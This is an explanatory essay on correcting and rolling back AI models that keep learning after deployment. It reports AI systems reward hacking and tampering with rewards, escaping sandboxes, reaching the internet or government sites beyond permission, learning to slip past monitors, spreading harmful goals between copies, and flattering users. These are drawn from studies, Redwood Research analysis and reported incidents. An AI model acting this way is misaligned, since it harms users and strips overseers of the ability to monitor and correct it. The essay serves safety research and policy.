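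The two sides disagree partly about when human correction stops working. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes's argument is about future agents, and he doesn't test it on a current one. He exempts today's language models because they get most of their behaviour from human text. He thinks friendly behaviour is some evidence that a language model is friendly, but not that an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning is.

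Some readers questioned how general the problem is. One suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable systems, which would give them tools for alignment. Byrnes replied that he expected ordinary corrections to keep working on the language models of the time, and that he was concerned about systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought corrections would work in every case developers tested, then fail in an extreme case they hadn't tested.

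Continual learning would remove one familiar source of failure. A fixed model may behave badly in situations unlike its training, but as Byrnes points out in the same discussion, an agent that keeps learning becomes familiar with new situations as it encounters them. He names two exceptions. Learning from an irreversible act, such as the agent copying itself out of its developer's control, comes too late, and an agent never learns about situations it deliberately avoids. His later essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes open-ended learning as a source of severe new alignment problems, because developers would have to align a system that keeps acquiring abilities by itself.

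### Agents that drift while they learn

Researchers have already measured behaviour changes in much simpler agents that learn from their own work. Shao and colleagues let two small models train themselves on coding problems for 200 steps and tested them with harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although the models' own training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

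Forgetting could explain these results, because the self-training didn't reward refusals. If so, the loss of safety was a side effect of learning something else, and could have happened without any reward for harmful behaviour.

Notes alone can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model solve programming problems for three rounds and write down strategies that worked. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The rate at which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The weights were the same in both tests, so deleting the notes would have reversed the whole change.

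A simulated customer service agent changed more abruptly. It stayed about equally safe for 50 rounds of conversation, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds to people who shouldn't have received them. All four conditions for selection were present, and the new behavior became established after a single striking success. This was one run, with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that sudden drift can happen but not how often.

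In a related test, the researchers wrote histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance in which a simple action had always earned good feedback. One medical agent had learned that reassurance worked, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against users or their employers in about 72 per cent of cases, and they never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the figure measures how easily agents follow a bad pattern, not how often such patterns arise in real work. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the rate to 51 per cent.

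Drift can also come from choosing among answers. One system that optimized its own workflow for coding tasks began generating three answers and combining them. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the combining step tended to select detailed answers. When one answer only simulated malicious software and another communicated with an attacker's server, that step selected the working version.

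The loss of safety may not reverse by itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks and measured every 20 steps how often they carried out harmful requests. The rate rose sharply at the start and stayed high for every model, even though all the stored experiences came from harmless tasks. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

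Das and colleagues tested whether self-revision causes such failures. Their agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to invented emails, calendars, bank details and medical records. Ordinary tasks first gave an agent reasons to become quicker or more thorough, and it could revise its instructions, memory or skills. The researchers then froze these changes and gave the agent new tasks that it could complete safely. They gave the same tasks to an otherwise identical agent that had never revised anything.

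The revised agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unrevised agents failed none. This contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers kept only tests that the unrevised agent had passed, then rewrote them to find cases where the revised agent failed. A fairer comparison counts every version of the tests they tried, of which the revised agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the unrevised agents failed 833 (24 per cent). The researchers still rewrote these tests to provoke failures, so we can't infer from these results how often the agents would fail in ordinary use.

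Agents that revised their skills failed 56 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 39 per cent for agents that revised their instructions and 37 per cent for those that revised their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, so every later task that used the tool exposed them by default. Revised instructions often caused failures when an agent wrote that a rule suited to one task should "always" apply, and the new rule overrode an earlier safety rule.

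Das and colleagues then built a monitor that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of unresolved risk. On one model it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from instructions or memory but only 55 per cent of those from skills, because an agent's reasoning can show no sign of risk before it runs a faulty tool.

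These agents took a lesson too far or became less cautious, and none showed any sign of seeking influence. Their failures are much more like those in Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, where AI systems optimize proxies, than those in Part II, where policies seek influence.

### Motives that spread between copies

Redwood Research argues that a more dangerous change could begin in one copy and spread to the rest. Most fitness-seekers, AIs that want reward or selection for its own sake, would care only about the current task, so they might be fairly safe at first. But one copy might acquire an ambitious long-term goal while working, perhaps because someone gave it an enormous task, or because it told a lie and needed larger lies to cover it. A system that has always pursued reward might also realize that it is not being trained and start to consider what else it wants.

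A copy that cares only about today's reward has no reason to protect that motive or pass it on. But a copy with an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to recruit others through memory files, workplace chat, shared code or online training, because almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more workers. Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as a precedent for an odd trait spreading.

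The goal has to arise only once. If one task in a million produced it and the copies did a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one case on a given day would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Whether it spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy passes it to before somebody intervenes. If the average is 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one copy reaches about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies on average and dies out. If the average is 1.5, the number of newly affected copies grows by half in every round. Both figures are invented, and nobody has measured this average for a deployed system.

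The four designs would spread such a goal at different speeds. A shared notes file could carry it within minutes to every copy that reads the file. People could read the file too, unless the system stored its memories as lists of numbers that only a model can interpret. Averaging would dilute a change in one copy's weights. Central retraining would pass the goal on only if it affected the responses that earned reward. Per-copy learning would confine the goal to one copy unless the copies could also communicate.

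Redwood Research acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. It describes its analysis as speculative and calls this the most plausible route to a direct catastrophe inside an AI company "among implausible options". Fitness-seekers might also resist recruitment, since a copy that wants reward for its own task could earn it by reporting the ambitious copy. Ray and Goyal's experiments raise another doubt. A goal would have to survive being written down by one copy and read by another, but their models could rarely turn experience into a rule that helped on new tasks. However, the service agent changed its behaviour after only one well-rated refund, so a message can have an effect without being a good lesson.

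Learning during deployment could also teach a system to avoid its overseers even if it has no ambitious goal. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent building a research tool while a monitor blocks some of its actions. If the agent can learn from this, it may discover by trial and error which less suspicious actions get through. The monitor's refusals then act like the penalties in Christiano's 2021 story, and a memory file could carry the lesson from one task to the next.

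Redwood Research recommends limiting communication that people can't read and repeating alignment tests throughout deployment, because the motives a system had at launch may not last. It also proposes a new kind of safety test, in which testers would control only a small, perhaps random, fraction of a model's actions and try to make the system fail somewhere else, for example by spreading a harmful goal to copies they don't control. Safety tests usually assume that every copy of the model is hostile, and the testers choose all its actions.

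## Rolling back and correcting a model

Redwood Research's proposed safeguards could help a developer catch a harmful change early. Once the change has reached users, the quickest remedy is usually a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version. This is simplest when everyone uses the same weights and staff know which version last behaved well. Separate learning gives users different weights, and frequent updates make it harder to identify the last good version.

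### The steps of a rollback

Someone has to notice a fault before the model can be rolled back or corrected. Monitoring software can report a crash within minutes, but a change in the model's manner takes longer to recognize because each user sees only their own conversations.

Staff then have to work out which change caused the fault, and it may not be in the weights. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, some users of Claude Opus 4.1 got worse answers, malformed replies or faulty tool calls. Anthropic traced this to an update of the software that runs the model and reversed the update, according to its notice quoted by Willison. Restoring older weights wouldn't have helped. Anthropic also found the fault in Claude Opus 4.0, where it would have remained if staff had checked only Opus 4.1.

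Next, the developer restores the earlier weights together with the system prompt that suited them. Suppose a model was too cold, so staff added a line to the prompt telling it to be warm, then deleted that line when they released a warmer model. If they restore the old weights but keep the new prompt, users get the cold model without the correction.

Moving users to the restored version takes time because computers have to load its weights before they can answer requests. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this with GPT-4o. A cautious operator moves a small share of requests first, checks the results and then moves the rest.

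Finally, staff check that the fault has gone and that nothing will bring it back. OpenAI reported that a configuration update caused an outage in ChatGPT, Codex and its service for programmers by stopping an internal service from fetching user data. Engineers rolled the update back, but a bug prevented the deployment system from blocking the faulty configuration, so an automated process applied it again and caused a second disruption. An automated system that releases models several times a day could reinstate a faulty model in the same way.

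| Step | Versioned release | Updates every few hours | Copies that learn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Many complaints concern one version | Complaints are spread over many checkpoints | A complaint may concern a single copy |
| Identify the change | Compare the new version with the last one | Search the stored checkpoints | Search the history of that copy |
| Restore weights and prompt | Reload the previous version | Reload an earlier checkpoint and stop the updates | Reload an earlier state of that copy |
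| Shift traffic | Move everyone to one version | Move everyone, and block automatic releases | Replace copies one at a time |
| Verify | Test one version | Test again as learning resumes | Test each copy |

### Finding and storing the last good checkpoint

A model that changes every five hours goes through about 67 checkpoints in two weeks. If a fault appeared in one update and stayed, staff could find that update with about seven tests. They would test the middle checkpoint to see whether the fault began before or after it, then repeat this on the half where it began.

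Gradual drift has no first faulty checkpoint, so staff have to decide how much flattery is too much, roll back to a checkpoint below that level, and lose everything the model learned afterward. Undoing three weeks of drift would discard about 100 updates, including any that fixed bugs or improved the model's coding.

A large company can afford to store the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year takes about 1,750 terabytes. Storing enough to resume training takes more space, because the usual training methods also keep two running averages for every weight. The developer should also save the prompt, the reward function and the test results for each checkpoint.

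Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove the cause of the problem. If Cursor had reloaded a version of Composer from before it learned to make broken tool calls, but kept discarding the examples that contained them, Composer would probably have learned to make them again. The developer has to change the reward before restarting the updates. It also has to collect new conversations, because the latest ones come from the faulty checkpoints and don't show how the restored one would behave.

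### How faulty data survives

The old records cause trouble if they enter later training. Suppose a flattering checkpoint serves users for 4 days out of 60, and the developer trains its next major version on all the answers from those 60 days that earned a thumbs-up. If the flattering checkpoint earned a thumbs-up twice as often as the others, it wrote

(4 × 2) / (4 × 2 + 56 × 1) = 12.5 per cent

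of the training examples, although it was in service for less than 7 per cent of the time. The developer has withdrawn the checkpoint, but its answers are teaching its successor.

Removing only the answers that look flattering may not be enough. In the subliminal learning experiment, a preference for owls passed from one copy of a base model to another through number sequences alone. The safest course is to discard everything the faulty checkpoint wrote, which is possible only if each record is labeled with the checkpoint that wrote it.

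The fault can also survive outside those records. A reward model trained on the faulty checkpoint's ratings will keep rewarding the same style. The restored model will also read any notes the faulty one saved in users' accounts. Answers that people posted online may later enter a developer's pretraining data with no label to identify them.

### Restoring copies one at a time

If each copy learns separately, returning all of them to the launch version would be quick but would erase everything each had learned. In the example of the thousand hospitals, resetting every copy to fix a fault in Leeds would also erase the adjustments made at every other hospital.

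Restoring only the faulty copy requires saved earlier versions of it. Even if each user had a small add-on instead of a full private model, a month of daily snapshots for a million users would take 30,000 terabytes. Testing also grows with the number of copies. At just 100 test conversations per copy, a developer with a million copies would have to run and judge 100 million conversations for a single check.

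With merged learning, the order of repairs matters. If the developer restores the shared model but leaves the faulty copies running, the next merge will bring back part of the fault. Note-keeping is the easiest design to reverse, but staff still have to find every copy that read the faulty notes.

### Tay and Mythos Preview

The best-known chatbot failure caused by users is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to write like a good-natured young American woman and to improve through conversation. Within hours it began repeating users' racist and political remarks, and then it produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and took it offline in less than a day.

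Some of the worst messages from Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from a feature that let users make it repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published how much of the rest came from learning, so Tay is weaker evidence about online updates than its reputation suggests. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally reactivated Tay during testing, and it flooded its followers with repeated messages until the company shut it down again. Microsoft never returned a corrected Tay to service and launched a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

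Anthropic handled a fault much more smoothly in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos line. Staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a checkpoint that hadn't learned these habits, and changed the training environments to keep the model from relearning them.

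Microsoft's chatbot was exposed to people who wanted to corrupt it, and the public saw the result before the company could react. Anthropic, by contrast, was looking for signs of reward hacking, had a clean checkpoint, and made the correction before release.

Anthropic still had a wider problem after the rollback. By spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could cheat. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

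To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test system, attacked other computers and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models misbehaved as much. The flaws were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, but the experiment shows that a fault left in the training process can matter more than any one faulty checkpoint.

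### What restoring the weights leaves unchanged

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can roll back only the copies it controls. If Moonshot AI found a fault in Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model behind Composer 2, it could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't change Cursor's copy or make anyone install the correction.

A rollback also cannot undo people's reliance on a model or what they have done because of it. Users who depended on GPT-4o lost something when OpenAI replaced it, and the longer a version stays in service, the more people its removal may hurt. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post from the time of the flattering April 2025 update, in which a user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

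Agents leave more effects that a rollback can't undo, because they act on other people's systems. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents found public information on a website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the regulator found no access to nonpublic information, so the harm seems to have been small. But changing the model can't take back what the agents posted. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

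### Correcting forwards

A developer that doesn't want to lose recent improvements can train a corrected version instead, but the correction may bring new faults. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, with a version of the same name that flatters less and writes replies about 12 per cent shorter. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a test of mental health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

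Users who disliked flattery may still prefer the new version. But someone who gets a short, plain, wrong answer about a drug interaction is worse off, and is less likely to complain than someone who finds the chatbot annoying.

The withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra involved a similar choice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. A developer that trains hard against overreach may get a model that gives up too easily, and the next correction may push the model back toward overreach.

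### Correcting by stopping

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to incidents by stopping some of their training. Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped the most capable models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

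Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted a large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a warning of the most serious kind is a false alarm.

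Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August. In mid-August, Anthropic said that following the safeguards in its 186-page report would make it unnecessary to stop training its most capable models altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, it had dropped an earlier promise to pause if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

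OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to contact a public chatbot during training. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

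It also abandoned the model concerned, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". That is a stricter correction than a rollback, and it fits MacDermott's argument for discarding a model that fails a test.

While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, about six days after the company announced the pause. Condon reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

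Pausing training stops selection while the pause lasts, because no gradient updates can strengthen a fault. It doesn't remove anything the model has already learned. The benefit depends on what staff change during the pause, and rivals that keep training gain time on the company that stops.

### The case for continuing to train

Pauses and rollbacks are based on the assumption that a model is safer when it isn't changing. Christiano gives a reason to doubt this in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. In such a situation, a model may behave badly for a while when it meets unfamiliar conditions, but training on those conditions repairs it, and the bad decisions made in the meantime matter little.

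Suppose a tax assistant answers a million questions a day, and 2 per cent of them concern a rule that has just changed. If the model is frozen and gets all of these wrong, it will give 1.2 million wrong answers before its replacement arrives 60 days later. If the company retrained it every day and each round halved the errors, it would give about 40,000. The company could also put the new rule in the prompt, but that works only for changes that staff know about and can write down.

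Christiano states the goal formally. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions between collecting data and using the model trained on it. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Because the square root grows more slowly than T, the limit on average loss per decision shrinks over time. If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the limit on total loss is 10 after 100 decisions, or 0.1 each, and 1,000 after a million decisions, or 0.001 each. The limit is proportional to the delay k, so at the same rate of use, a release every 60 days has a limit 288 times as high as an update every five hours. This is only an upper limit, and a well-made frozen model could do far better.

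The guarantee is proven only for losses with a simple bowl shape, and neural network losses don't have one. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks because it was consistent with every experiment he knew of. He also assumed the developer is training on a good objective, which is a much harder condition to meet. His argument was meant to isolate the problem of finding such an objective.

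In simulations by Williams and colleagues, several rounds of retraining on user feedback made a chatbot better at manipulating the users who rewarded it. Retraining faster on the wrong objective produces the wrong behaviour sooner. This evidence makes it hard to accept one reader's later claim that techniques had improved enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved.

Christiano also didn't think that low stakes meant safety. He thought that even if every large change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, things could get steadily worse when people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing at each step. This is close to the failure described in the first part of his 2019 essay, and limiting the harm from each error doesn't prevent it.

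### When one error disables the correction

Retraining can fix an error only if people can still retrain the model. Christiano's definition therefore requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If a system shuts down its monitor, falsifies the data or copies itself beyond its developer's reach, later training may never correct it.

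The argument then fails completely. Suppose each of T decisions is worth 1 unit, so the total value at stake is T, and a single bad decision could lose all of it. Then ρ equals T and the formula limits the loss to T × √T, which is more than the total, so the limit guarantees nothing.

No published incident has gone that far, but recent ones have exposed weaknesses in the systems used to correct models. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this. The automatic stop also failed in September, and people had to step in.

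Freezing models at release wouldn't remove this danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the September incident happened in training, before any version was ready for the public. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in their security incidents. It has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution.

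A developer can set a different update policy for each system. It could update a code-suggestion model every two hours, because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion, while keeping the monitor frozen, separate and inaccessible to the model. An agent with access to a power grid or to its own training system would need thorough tests before each change, however much it might improve by learning during deployment.

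### Rules for models that change

Regulators have faced the same choice between freezing a system and letting it adapt. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine, hiring or policing, to assess them against strict requirements before sale. Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the first assessment.

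Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider decided in advance how the system and its performance might change, and recorded this in the technical documents for the first assessment. Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients, and its documents say that it will retrain the software every month within stated limits on accuracy. The company can do this without a new assessment, but it needs one if it starts using the software for children after an assessment that covered only adults.

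The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, the kind of feedback loop that *Performative Prediction* describes.

General-purpose language models come under separate provisions. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, anything a provider does to a model after starting its main pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that changed every five hours would therefore still count as the same model, and the provider would have to keep its documentation up to date throughout.

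In 2022, Congress authorised the US Food and Drug Administration to use predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a plan with its device, describing the intended changes, how it will retrain and test the software, and the risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The agency's guidance covers changes that differ between hospitals or patients as well as changes that reach every device, so it allows for something like per-copy learning.

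This kind of plan suits a detector of irregular heartbeats, because the manufacturer can say what might change and set a minimum accuracy. It suits a chatbot less well, because nobody would list more flattery as a planned change, and the plan's tests would catch it only if somebody had thought to measure it. OpenAI missed it when reviewing GPT-4o in April 2025 because its tests didn't measure flattery.

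Developers' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests when a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, covers new frontier models, unexpectedly large gains from small updates, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

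The time limits matter when updates are frequent. If each five-hour update raised effective compute by 0.1 per cent, comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would never show a notable change. A fourfold increase would take about 1,390 updates, or more than nine months, so the six-month limit would apply first. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now publishes Risk Reports.

A model can become more flattering or deceptive without becoming more capable, so capability thresholds don't detect changes in character. Developers can still choose to test for such changes, and OpenAI published new safety results for GPT-6 Luna when it replaced the version in ChatGPT.

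Rules that apply at release also come too late for faults that cause harm before then. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, when OpenAI's own agents got out of control.
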